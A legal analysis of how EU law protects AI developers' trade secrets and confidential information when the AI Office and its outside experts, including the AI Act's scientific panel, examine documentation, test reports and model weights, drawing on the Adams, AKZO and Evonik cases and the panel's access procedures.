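# Trade secrets, business confidentiality and professional secrecy when regulators' advisers examine AI developers' information

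## What AI developers keep secret, and who needs to see it

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The European Union regulates such models through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act places duties on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, is responsible for supervision. The heaviest duties concern systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is among these most capable models if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

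The AI Office relies partly on outside experts to judge these models, and providers keep much of the information those experts need secret. EU law protects that information as a trade secret or as confidential business information. Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty also imposes professional secrecy, a duty not to disclose protected information learned in public service, even after that service ends.

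Suppose the AI Office asks an outside expert whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network. The expert can try the public version, but it refuses such requests, which shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion. The expert would rather read the provider's own test results, which may record how the model performed before the provider added the safeguards. Details of the training and access to a copy of the model with the safeguards off would also help. The provider replies that all of this is a trade secret. The provider may well be right, but that does not determine whether the expert gets to see the material.

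### The information at stake

Providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's unofficial marked-up text of the Act, sets out the minimum contents in Annex XI. These include the model's architecture and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. When the Commission evaluates a model itself, it can also demand source code and, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

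| Information | What an expert could learn | What a competitor could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation: architecture, number of parameters, design choices and the reasons for them, computing power | Whether the model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, and whether the provider's account of it hangs together | A worked design with its reasoning, and a fair estimate of the provider's costs |
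| Training data and methods: sources, filtering, quantities, fine-tuning | Whether hazardous material went into the model, and whether test questions leaked into the training data and inflated the scores | A recipe that works, without the bill for the experiments that failed |
| Internal test reports | What the model did under attack, and which tests the provider never ran | The product's weak points and the provider's testing methods |
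| Source code | Whether the safeguards operate as the provider describes them | Software for training or running large models, ready for reuse |
| Model weights | How the model behaves without its safeguards, and something of how it works inside | The finished model |

The entries on competitors are inferences from what each item contains, and a competitor's actual gain would depend on how old the information is and how far ahead the provider was. Still, the differences between the rows are large. A rival that copies the weights can run the model as soon as it has enough computers, whereas one that reads the documentation still has to build its own model.

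The item that is most dangerous to lose is not always the one an expert needs most. An expert may be able to answer the question about the hospital network faster from a frank test report than from the weights, and sharing the report exposes the provider to much less risk.

### What counts as a trade secret

The legal test comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive. Under its Article 2(1), information is a trade secret only if it meets all of these conditions:

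- It is secret. People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, either as a body or "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components".
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

Model weights easily qualify as trade secrets if the provider guards them on its own servers. Once the provider publishes them, they fail the first condition, secrecy, no matter how much they cost to train, but the training code and data may still qualify.

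Training data is a harder case. The legal scholars Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that the conditions suit bounded, structured know-how better than huge collections of text gathered from public sources. This seems right for the text itself, because a public web page does not become secret when a company downloads it. But the first condition also covers configuration and assembly, so a provider can plausibly claim secrecy for how it selected, filtered and proportioned the data, though not for all of its training data as a single secret.

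Some test reports may not count as trade secrets. A report that a model gives useful help to hackers is valuable to the provider mainly because publishing it would hurt sales. Under Recital 14, in the directive's explanatory preamble, information is commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's "business or financial interests". On that reading, an embarrassing test result has commercial value. But under the same recital, the holder should also have a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential, and it is debatable whether a company has a legitimate interest in hiding a danger.

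That argument matters less under the AI Act, which protects confidential business information as well as trade secrets. This wider category covers company information whose disclosure could harm the company, whether or not it meets the directive's conditions. A release schedule or the price that a provider pays for computing power would normally fall within it. The Act does not define "confidential business information", and the Commission's wording varies; its 2026 regulation refers to "business secrets and other confidential information".

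### Whether a provider can refuse a regulator

Trade secret law does not entitle a provider to refuse an official request for information. The directive gives remedies against the unlawful acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets, but under Article 3(2) each of these acts is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 1(2)(b) also preserves rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to administrative or judicial authorities, in the public interest, so that those authorities can perform their duties. An official who obtains a training recipe through a valid request has therefore acquired it lawfully.

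Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request documents or other information from a provider, and the provider "shall supply" what the request specifies. Article 92 likewise requires the provider to give access to the model itself on request. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these articles makes an exception for trade secrets.

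The drafting of Article 53 supports the same conclusion. The Act expressly preserves trade secret protection when providers give documentation to companies that build products on their models. That reservation is missing from the duty to give the AI Office fuller documentation, which suggests that the legislators left it out deliberately.

The directive does govern what happens after the disclosure. Under recital 18, public authorities that acquire a trade secret lawfully are still bound by their duties of confidentiality. Under Article 4(3), anyone who discloses a trade secret without the holder's consent, in breach of a confidentiality agreement "or any other duty not to disclose", acts unlawfully. So does anyone who uses the secret in breach of a duty to limit its use. Article 4(4) extends liability to recipients who knew, or ought to have known, where the information came from. If an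 expert reads a training recipe for the AI Office and passes it to a rival, the provider can therefore pursue both the expert and the rival in the national courts. But this liability depends on a duty that another rule or a contract has to create.

Article 5 requires a court to dismiss the trade secret holder's claim in four cases. They cover exercising freedom of expression and information, including press freedom; revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest; workers' disclosures to their representatives, where the representatives need the information to do their job; and protecting a legitimate interest recognised by EU or national law. The misconduct exception matters most to an outside expert. If an expert discovered that a provider had hidden a dangerous test result from the AI Office and told a newspaper, the expert could invoke this exception.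 An expert who went to a newspaper only because they thought a lawful model was too dangerous would have a much weaker case, since there might be no misconduct to reveal.

A provider that gives a secret to an EU institution also risks the institution releasing it. Article 1(2)(c) of the directive preserves the rules under which institutions may release information they hold, including Regulation 1049/2001 on public access to documents. That regulation has an exception for commercial interests, but the provider depends on the institution to apply it properly.

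### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, the national market surveillance authorities that police products, the notified bodies that certify them, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". The last category includes outside experts.

Article 78(1) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, expressly including source code. It also protects inspections, investigations, audits, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. The secrecy therefore serves the regulator as well as the provider. For example, an expert who knows which tests the Commission is about to run is not allowed to warn the provider.

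Article 78 protects trade secrets subject to the exceptions in Article 5 of the directive, so the defence for revealing misconduct still applies. But that defence is less secure for panel members and the evaluators whom the Commission appoints, because Article 339 of the Treaty separately binds them and its text contains no such exceptions.

Article 78(2) allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by AI systems and for exercising their powers. The Act does not define "strictly necessary". A sensible reading is that the AI Office must make the less intrusive request when that is enough, so it should not ask for a model's weights if a test report would answer its question. But an authority often cannot tell what information it needs until it has seen it. For example, if the AI Office suspects that a provider left a test with worse results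 out of its documentation, it has to justify a request for results that may not exist.

How much this limit hampers regulators is disputed. The lawyer Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that Article 78 sets a high threshold for authorities while companies can obstruct them by doing little more than asserting confidentiality. This overstates the law. The words "strictly necessary" limit what an authority may request but do not let the provider choose whether to answer, and some of the wording that Gauci puts in quotation marks does not appear in Article 78. His reading also does not fit the purpose stated in Recital 167, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* prints beneath the article. The recital presents confidentiality as a means to trustful cooperation between authorities.

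His practical complaint is stronger, because Article 78 has no procedure or deadline for settling a dispute over what is strictly necessary. A provider that sends heavily redacted documents and a letter about trade secrets may be in breach of Article 91, but the AI Office still has to establish that, and its expert cannot see the redacted material in the meantime.

Article 78(2) requires authorities to protect the data they obtain with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and to delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Deletion may take years, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine and may need its evidence for much of that time. The paragraph covers authorities, not their advisers, but the European Commission's 2026 regulation partly closes this gap by applying it to the evaluators the Commission appoints. Other parts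 of Article 78 allow authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. They also allow the Commission and Member States, where necessary, to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

The 2026 amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change Article 78. Osborne Clarke marks no change to it, and the list of amendments in the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) has no entries between Articles 77 and 95. The amendment did, however, increase the number of people who may see developers' information. A new Article 75a allows the AI Office to appoint external experts and auditors when it supervises certain AI systems, including many that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. Article 78 applies to those experts as it does to anyone else who helps apply the Act.

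The duty of confidentiality in Article 78 took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's power to request information under Article 91. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* incorrectly lists Article 78's start date as 2 August 2026.

Two provisions require that information obtained from providers, "including trade secrets", be handled under Article 78. Article 53(7) covers what authorities obtain under Article 53, chiefly the technical documentation. Article 55(3) covers what they obtain under the extra duties for models with systemic risk, such as risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. The phrase "including trade secrets" is further evidence against a right to refuse, since it would be pointless if providers could withhold their trade secrets. Answers to wider questions under Article 91, and whatever an evaluator sees under Article 92, need no such provision,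 because Article 78(1) already covers everything that people obtain in carrying out their tasks under the Act.

### Which experts, and which safeguard

Outside experts come to a provider's secrets by different routes:

- Panel members sit on the scientific panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office and whose appointment the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates to 1 June 2026.
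- Appointed evaluators are independent experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model on its behalf.
- Contracted evaluators test a model under an agreement with the provider, and owe their secrecy mainly to that agreement.

A legislator can protect a developer's secrets by restricting what experts see, or by letting them see the information and requiring them to keep it confidential. The rules for the panel lean towards restriction. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office weighs each request against the provider's trade secrets and shares the answer only with the few members working on the task. The rules for appointed evaluators rely more on confidentiality. These evaluators can get the same access as the provider's own employees, but have a duty of secrecy.

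The methods can also be combined, as in trade secret litigation. Article 9 of the directive allows a court to restrict access to documents to a limited number of people, and forbids those people, including experts, to use or disclose what they read. The ban continues after the trial and ends only if a court finds that the information was never a trade secret or if the information becomes generally known.

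Restricting what an expert can see works before any harm occurs, but it may leave the expert guessing about the hospital network. A duty of silence lets the expert look properly, but its penalties apply only after somebody has talked, when a rival may already have the recipe.

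## Stanley Adams, AKZO and the duty of professional secrecy

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the duty of professional secrecy in a single sentence. It forbids members of the EU institutions, members of committees, and officials and other servants of the Union to disclose information "of the kind covered by the obligation of professional secrecy", even after they leave their posts. The article gives examples (information about companies, their business relations and the components of their costs) but does not define the term or set a penalty. The courts have worked out most of the duty's content, largely in competition cases, because the Commission has long had the power to demand companies' internal papers. Older judgments cite the article under its former numbers, 214 and 287.

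### What happened to Stanley Adams

Stanley Adams worked in Basel for Hoffmann-La Roche, a Swiss pharmaceutical company that dominated the market for several vitamins. On 25 February 1973 he wrote to the European commissioner for competition to say that Roche was breaking the competition rules. The European Court of Justice's *Stenlijs Džordžs Adamss pret Eiropas Kopienu Komisiju* (1985), the Latvian text of Adams v Commission (Case 145/83), records that he marked the letter personal and confidential and asked the Commission not to connect his name with the matter. He planned to leave Roche that summer and start a meat business near Rome, and said he would then testify on oath in any court. In the following months he met two Commission officials in Brussels and sent photocopies of internal papers, including 14 "Management Information" notes.

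In October 1974, a year after Adams had left the company, Commission officials visited Roche's subsidiaries in Paris and Brussels and tried to get their own copies of the same documents. Roche's staff denied knowing about them. The officials then handed over photocopies from which they had removed the marks and handwritten notes they thought might identify the source, and Roche's staff confirmed that the documents were genuine.

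On 8 November Alder, a Swiss lawyer for Roche, visited the Commission. He explained Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code, on economic espionage, and hinted that if the Commission identified its informant, Roche would supply the data the investigators needed and would not seek a prosecution. The Commission refused on 6 December. Its officials thought he was bluffing and did not try to find Adams to warn him. On 18 December Alder filed a criminal complaint in Bern, using the edited copies to identify Adams as the main suspect.

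Swiss police arrested Adams on 31 December as he crossed the border from Italy with his family. They held him in solitary confinement and questioned his wife, who killed herself on 10 January 1975. In early February, after someone had written anonymously to ask the Commission to help Adams, its director-general for competition confirmed to Alder by telephone that Adams was the informant. Adams was released in March on bail of 25,000 francs, which the Commission later refunded, and it also paid his lawyers. A Basel court convicted him in his absence in July 1976 and gave him a one-year suspended sentence.

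The Basel court convicted Adams of economic espionage and betraying trade secrets. Donnez (1980) told the European Parliament, in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee*, that the espionage article dated from a 1914 wartime decree against spying for foreign powers, and that Swiss judges had since applied it to the secrets of private companies. The court accepted that Roche had an interest worthy of protection in keeping its trade practices secret, although the Commission had fined Roche for those practices three weeks earlier. Donnez doubted that a company could have a protectable interest in concealing conduct that Switzerland's trade agreement with the European Community condemned.

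### Why the Commission was liable

Adams sued the Commission in 1983. The Commission argued that it no longer owed him secrecy after he left Roche because he had offered to testify in open court. The European Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the Treaty article mentions information about companies only as an example, using the words "in particular", and that the duty also covers information a private person volunteers on condition of anonymity. Adams had put no time limit on his request for anonymity, and his offer to appear as a witness, with a witness's safeguards, did not release the Commission from its duty in other settings.

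The Court did not base liability on the telephone call. By then Adams had admitted to the police that he had given the Commission information, and the call was not decisive in his conviction. The Court described the handover of the edited copies as imprudent. The Commission did not know how Roche circulated its papers internally, so it could not be sure that its editing had removed every clue. The Court left open whether this mistake alone would have made the Commission liable.

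The Commission's decisive failure came after Alder's visit, when it knew that Roche was trying to identify the informant and meant to have him prosecuted. From then on, the Commission had to take "every possible step to warn the applicant" (English text quoted in Fabri 2012, *The Price of Whistle blowing*). It let almost a month pass without looking for Adams, although his first letter had said roughly where he intended to live.

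The Court halved the damages because Adams had also been negligent. He had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him, or asked how it would use them. He had also gone back to Switzerland without making enquiries, although he must have known the risk under Swiss law.

Fabri, a Maltese legal scholar, calls the reduction outrageous. He argues that an informant has no right to follow an investigation, so the Court should not have blamed Adams for not doing so. This is persuasive about the investigation, but it does not address the point about the documents, because Adams was best placed to know what they would reveal to Roche. Fabri is wrong, however, to say that the Court blamed Adams for not keeping the Commission informed of his whereabouts. It held that the Commission should have searched for him even without an exact address.

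The Commission was slow to compensate Adams. It made a voluntary payment of £25,000 in May 1980, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1984), the record of the UK Parliament. Hansard's *Mr Stanley Adams* (1986) records that the British government was still expecting the Commission to make an offer eight months after the judgment. An encyclopedia entry that Fabri quotes puts the settlement at £200,000, about 40% of Adams's total costs.

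An AI developer could lose a secret in much the same way as Adams lost his anonymity, although he was an informant rather than a company protecting its technology, and officials rather than outside experts exposed him. An expert who removes a model's name from a test report cannot know what a rival's engineers would still recognise in it. The developer is better placed to know, and the Court's division of blame gives it a reason to point out what is sensitive. If it hands over a report without doing so, it may recover only part of its loss.

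### AKZO and the right to go to court first

AKZO Chemie, a Dutch chemicals company, complained instead that the Commission had deliberately given its documents to a competitor. Engineering and Chemical Supplies, a small British firm, had accused AKZO of trying to drive it out of the market for organic peroxides, which manufacturers use to make plastics and to bleach flour. AKZO objected that some of the documents in the case contained business secrets. The Commission disagreed, and in December 1984 it sent those documents to the British firm before telling AKZO of its decision.

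In AKZO Chemie v Commission (Case 53/85), decided in 1986, the Court annulled that decision because the Commission had made it impossible for AKZO to go to court in time. That ground was sufficient, so the Court did not examine whether the documents contained secrets.

Under the judgment, the Commission may show a complainant some confidential information if the investigation requires it, but never business secrets. Otherwise a company could lodge a complaint just to read a competitor's files. Postbank v Commission (1996, available on BAILII) describes business secrets as information that can seriously harm a company merely by reaching another person, even if the public never sees it. An AI developer's training recipe fits that description well.

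The Commission decides whether a document contains business secrets, but AKZO requires it to follow a fixed order:

1. It hears the company's views.
2. It adopts a decision, with reasons, and notifies the company.
3. It waits long enough for the company to ask the Court to prevent the disclosure.

The waiting period matters because a later judgment cannot make a competitor forget what it has read.

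An expert who advises the AI Office is not a complainant, so the absolute ban in AKZO does not apply directly. The European Court of Justice's 1994 judgment in SEP v Commission (C-36/92 P) is closer. SEP, a Dutch electricity company, did not want to give the Commission its gas contract with the Norwegian supplier Statoil. It feared that the Commission would pass the contract to Dutch officials with an interest in Gasunie, a rival supplier partly owned by the Dutch state. The Court did not think the officials' duty of secrecy was enough protection, because they could hardly ignore the contract when they dealt with Gasunie's affairs. SEP still had to give the Commission the contract, but the Commission would have to go through the AKZO steps before passing it on.

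The same problem arises when an AI expert reads one developer's files and joins a rival a year later. Even if the expert discloses nothing, they will still avoid the experiments that failed at the first company.

The Commission has since written the AKZO steps into its competition procedure. Under a 2011 decision quoted in the European Court of Justice's *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017), a company that objects to disclosure can take its objection to the hearing officer, an independent arbiter. If the hearing officer approves the disclosure, the Commission must notify the company and wait at least a week before disclosing the information. The hearing officer may also approve disclosing a genuine secret where there is "an overriding interest" in its disclosure, which is more flexible than AKZO's rule for complainants.

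German competition law allows a similar balancing exercise even when the recipient is a competitor. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Disclosure of Trade and Business Secrets in German Antitrust Investigations* (2024) describes a dispute over the German cartel office's plan to give the mapping company TomTom information from its investigation of Google. The German Federal Court of Justice held that the office may disclose such information if disclosure is proportionate, and that the interests in favour of disclosure need not be public.

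A week is little time, and suing does not by itself stop the disclosure, so the company must also ask for an interim order. The Court of First Instance (2007) records that Pergan, a German peroxide maker, decided not to ask for one because the conditions were so strict, and that the Commission published the disputed passages before Pergan's case came to judgment. According to Competition Policy International (2016), the interim relief cases of Akzo Nobel and Evonik Degussa opened the way in November 2012 for companies to have publication suspended while they sue.

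In 2025 the Court applied similar reasoning to automated decisions about individuals. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the company that made the assessment invoked trade secrets when the customer asked how it worked. The Court held that the company must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a national court, which then weighs the competing interests. It also held that national law may not rule out access simply because the information includes a trade secret.

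### What information the duty protects, and for how long

The standard test comes from the Court of First Instance's *Bank Austria Creditanstalt AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2006), a judgment of what is now the EU's General Court (T-198/03). The Commission had fined several Austrian banks for fixing interest rates, and Bank Austria wanted to keep part of the decision out of the published version. It lost. For professional secrecy to protect information, the court held, all of these conditions must be met:

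- Only a limited number of people know the information.
- Its disclosure could cause serious harm to the person who provided it or to others.
- The interests that disclosure could harm are, objectively, worthy of protection.

The last condition requires a judgment about whose interests deserve protection, and it has been decisive in several cases. When the Commission planned to publish a fuller account of a hydrogen peroxide cartel, the companies objected that their customers would use it to sue them. According to the EU General Court's *Akzo Nobel and Others v Commission* (2015), the hearing officer replied that when a company has been fined for a cartel, its interest in hiding the details of what it did deserves no special protection. The General Court dismissed the companies' challenge.

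Pergan won on the same condition. The Commission had closed its case against the company because it lacked evidence of any involvement recent enough to punish, but the published decision described Pergan as a participant in a cartel. The decision was not addressed to Pergan, so the company had no proper way to contest that finding. The court therefore held that its reputation deserved protection.

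The Basel judges who convicted Adams had asked much the same question about Roche's secrets and sided with the company. Roche would probably have failed the Bank Austria test. That test could protect an AI developer's training recipe but not a memo about hiding test results from the AI Office, even if both were in the same file.

Protection also weakens with age. Evonik Degussa (C-162/15 P) arose from the same hydrogen peroxide cartel, which Evonik had reported to the Commission in 2002 in return for immunity from fines. The European Court of Justice held that information at least five years old is presumed to be no longer secret or confidential, unless the company shows that it is still an essential part of its commercial position or someone else's. Evonik failed to show this, according to the law firm MLGTS, but won because the hearing officer had wrongly refused to consider some of its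 objections to publication. A European Court of Justice press release (2018) on Baumeister (C-15/16) shows that the presumption also applies to financial regulators' files.

An AI developer may replace a model within months, so details of how it trained the old one can lose most of their value well before the five-year presumption applies. But a developer that still uses the same data-filtering software after six years has a good argument for keeping it secret. The presumption also does not entitle a former expert to publish as soon as five years have passed, because the developer may be able to rebut it and the expert would bear the risk of guessing wrong.

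It also does not help an expert who needs a document now. Evonik's dispute lasted almost five years, from the hearing officer's decision in May 2012 to the judgment in March 2017.

### Whether Article 339 binds outside experts

A university researcher who advises the AI Office for a few weeks is not an official or a member of an EU institution. "Other servants" is a term from EU staff law for people whom the institutions employ on different terms from officials, such as temporary staff and special advisers. The term would be hard to apply to a researcher whom the Commission only pays for a task.

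"Members of committees" could plausibly cover the scientific panel, a standing body under EU law whose members the Commission appoints. The phrase does not obviously cover an expert who tests a single model, still less the staff of a testing company. Adams does not settle the question, because the Court based its broad reading of the article on the words "in particular", which introduce the examples of protected information. The list of people has no similar wording.

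EU legislators have usually avoided the problem by naming more people as bound by secrecy. The competition regulation quoted in Evonik Degussa extends secrecy to "other persons working under the supervision" of the authorities, and to national experts who attend its advisory committee. Better Regulation's *Article 17 Professional secrecy* (2004), from the EU's merger rules, uses the same phrase about supervision. The financial markets directive at issue in Baumeister, quoted in the judgment on BAILII, covers everyone who works or has worked for the regulator, as well as the auditors and experts it instructs.

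The AI rules take the same approach. Article 13 of the European Commission's regulation on the scientific panel requires members to comply with Article 339 and sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the 2026 regulation binds the evaluators the Commission appoints. These clauses would be largely unnecessary if the Treaty clearly covered outside experts on its own. The safer view is that experts owe this duty because a regulation extends it to them. An evaluator who works only under a contract with the developer does not owe that duty.

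### What can happen to an expert who leaks

The European Commission may dismiss a panel member who breaks the duty of secrecy, or take "all appropriate measures", but its regulation names no measure other than dismissal. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and the duty continues after they leave, when the Commission can no longer dismiss them. The Commission has more power over its own former officials, because EU staff rules allow it to withhold part of their pensions for a time.

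The AI Act contains no fine for an expert who leaks a company's secrets, even one who sells them to a rival. Its fines apply mainly to companies that develop, sell or use AI, and to the bodies that certify AI products. The Commission can fine a provider that withholds a test report from the AI Office, and a certification body can be fined for lacking procedures to keep its staff from disclosing secrets.

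The provider can seek damages from the Union under Article 340 of the Treaty, which makes the Union liable for damage that its institutions, or its servants in the performance of their duties, cause. Since Adams, the Court has generally required a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule that protects individuals, and proof that the breach caused a loss. These requirements can limit what a claimant recovers. In Idromacchine v Commission (T-88/09, 2011), the Commission had said in a published decision that an Italian manufacturer had supplied defective tanks. The General Court found a breach of professional secrecy, but awarded only €20,000 for the harm to the company's reputation and rejected the rest of its claim.

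An outside expert who leaks information may not count as a servant of the Union, so the provider would do better to show that the Commission itself was careless, for example in choosing the expert or securing the files. The Adams judgment also suggests that the Commission must warn the provider promptly when it learns of a leak, so that the provider can limit the damage.

The Adams judgment also helps a provider that discovers a leak late. Claims against the Union normally expire after five years, and the Commission argued that Adams had sued too late. The Court rejected that argument because he could not have known about Alder's visit until the Commission mentioned it in its defence.

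National law offers the most direct route against the expert. The provider can bring a civil claim for breach of trade secrecy, and the expert may also face criminal penalties, which the Trade Secrets Directive leaves to the Member States. In France, people who reveal secrets entrusted to them through their profession or a temporary assignment face up to a year in prison and a fine of €15,000 under Article 226-13 of the Criminal Code. Other countries define the offence differently, so two panel members who leak the same document may face different penalties. Up to a fifth of the panel may also be nationals of countries outside the EU and the European Economic Area, and a court in the EU may have little practical power over an expert who lives in one of those countries.

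## The AI Act's scientific panel

The scientific panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose AI models and can formally warn it about dangerous ones. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets its working rules. Members are bound by professional secrecy under Article 339 TFEU. Even so, the AI Office can refuse to show them a provider's documents, and it must weigh the provider's trade secrets when deciding.

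### The panel's work and its members

Most of the panel's work is technical advice. According to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), members help develop tests and benchmarks, advise on which models carry systemic risk, and support national market surveillance authorities that ask for help.

The panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do this when it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents or test the model, but it does not have to.

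The European Commission filled all 60 seats on the panel on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of several fields, ranging from testing models to protecting model weights from theft. Most members work in academia, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector, according to the Commission's page on the panel, updated in November 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland is the chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium is the vice-chair.

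Judging by the nationalities on the Commission's list, 11 of the panel's 60 members come from outside the EU and the European Economic Area, one fewer than the maximum. Their countries include Canada, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. No country inside the area may have more than three members.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers or users lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, and how far people can still monitor what models do. AI companies hold much of the evidence on these subjects. Panel members can test public versions of a model and hold hearings with outside groups, but they need the Commission's help to get internal records.

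### Independence, secrecy and publication

Article 10 of the regulation forbids panel members from working for a provider or having a contract with one during their term if this "could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The Commission's call for applicants left out that condition and banned every contractual relationship with a provider. Read literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, so the regulation's wording is more workable.

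The ban applies to the expert personally. Some researchers work for organisations that test models under contract with a provider, and it is unclear whether the ban covers them, but they must disclose such ties. In the declaration of interests, applicants list their current investments and their jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, including funding for their institution. The Commission publishes members' declarations, so a provider or a journalist can check them.

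Neither the regulation nor the duty of secrecy prevents a panel member from joining a provider the day after their term ends.

Article 13 requires members to follow the Commission's security rules on classified and sensitive non-classified information, in addition to the declaration of confidentiality and the duty under Article 339. The declaration covers all confidential information members learn through the panel's work, so it protects the AI Office's plans as well as a provider's secrets.

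The Commission reports that every member signed the declaration before starting work. Its call for applicants suggests that the Commission can dismiss a member based solely on its own opinion that they have breached Article 339.

Under Article 12, the scientific panel's secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The article does not specify whether the secretariat should withhold the whole opinion or only the sensitive passages. Withholding only the sensitive passages fits better with Regulation 1049/2001 on public access to documents, which requires institutions to release the parts of a document that no exception covers. Qualified alerts are not on the list of documents to be published.

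### How the panel obtains a provider's documents

The panel cannot write to a provider itself. Article 91(3) of the Act allows the Commission to send an information request on the panel's behalf, and the 2025 regulation lays down the procedure:

1. The Commission consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur, the member in charge of the task, together with two contributors.
2. The rapporteur drafts a request that names all three and states its purpose. It must show that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from carrying out the task. It must also show that the amount, scope, detail and type of information do not exceed what the task needs.
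3. At least a third of the panel's members authorise the rapporteur to submit the request to the AI Office.
4. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It has two weeks from receiving the complete request, and must give the panel reasons if it refuses.
5. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send the provider an information request.
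6. Before the AI Office grants access to the answer, the rapporteur declares that they will use the information only for the stated purpose, and describes how they will keep it confidential.
7. The AI Office gives the rapporteur and contributors access by secure means for a limited time, which it can extend for good reason.

The AI Office can still refuse access at the end if the rapporteur's description gives it grounds to foresee a risk to data security or confidentiality. The provider may already have answered by then, in which case the Commission would hold the documents but the experts who asked for them could not read them.

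Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission "may" send the provider a request for information, but it does not have to, even when the panel has fully justified the request. The two-week deadline covers only the AI Office's assessment. The Commission has no time limit for sending the request and chooses how long the provider has to answer. If the AI Office asks the rapporteur for more detail, the panel's request does not count as complete until the detail arrives.

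Article 91(3) of the AI Act contains a cross-reference error. It refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", which covers the selection of experts, but the tasks are in Article 68(3). The implementing regulation cites the correct paragraph, but it is less clear about who must sign the declaration on use. Its Article 17 mentions only the rapporteur, whereas under recital 12 the declaration should come from "the requesting members", which includes the contributors. Since the contributors read the same documents, the AI Office would be wise to ask the rapporteur and both contributors to sign.

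A more serious gap affects alerts that members prepare on their own initiative, as Article 7 allows them to do at any time. Only an appointed rapporteur can submit a request for documents, and the regulation does not require anyone to appoint one for work that members start themselves. Read literally, it would prevent members who suspect a danger that the AI Office has overlooked from requesting the evidence until the Commission had made one of them a rapporteur. The panel's rules of procedure could ease this, but the panel can adopt only rules that its secretariat has proposed and agreed to. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

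### A worked example

Suppose the AI Office asks the panel about the model that might help an amateur hack a hospital. The rapporteur and two contributors decide they need the provider's report on tests from before it added the safeguards.

In a hypothetical case, the rapporteur circulates a draft request on 1 March. The panel has 60 members, so 20 must authorise the request, and they do so by 8 March. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, the only period in this timetable fixed by law, and it agrees on 22 March. The Commission writes to the provider a week later and allows three weeks for an answer. If everyone keeps to time, the requested report arrives on 19 April, seven weeks after the rapporteur circulated the draft.

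Three people, or 5% of the panel, may read the report. The call for applicants referred to "one or more contributors", which would have allowed a larger team, but the regulation sets the number of contributors at two.

Suppose the report shows that the model gave an untrained tester real help. The rapporteur drafts a qualified alert, which needs a simple majority of all 60 members, or 31 votes. The regulation restricts access to the report to the three members working on the task, so at least 28 of those votes must come from members who have not read it. The three can presumably tell their colleagues what they concluded and describe the kind of evidence in general terms, but how much detail they may give is unclear.

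The vote therefore depends largely on whether members trust the rapporteur. The alert fails if 30 of the other 57 members are unwilling to back a warning on evidence they have not seen. Not voting has the same effect as voting against, since an alert needs a majority of the whole membership. The rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, which would make an alert easier to pass because members who do not object by a deadline normally count as agreeing.

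If the alert passes, the AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to launch measures or close the alert. If it launches measures, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on them. These need not be the same three people who read the report.

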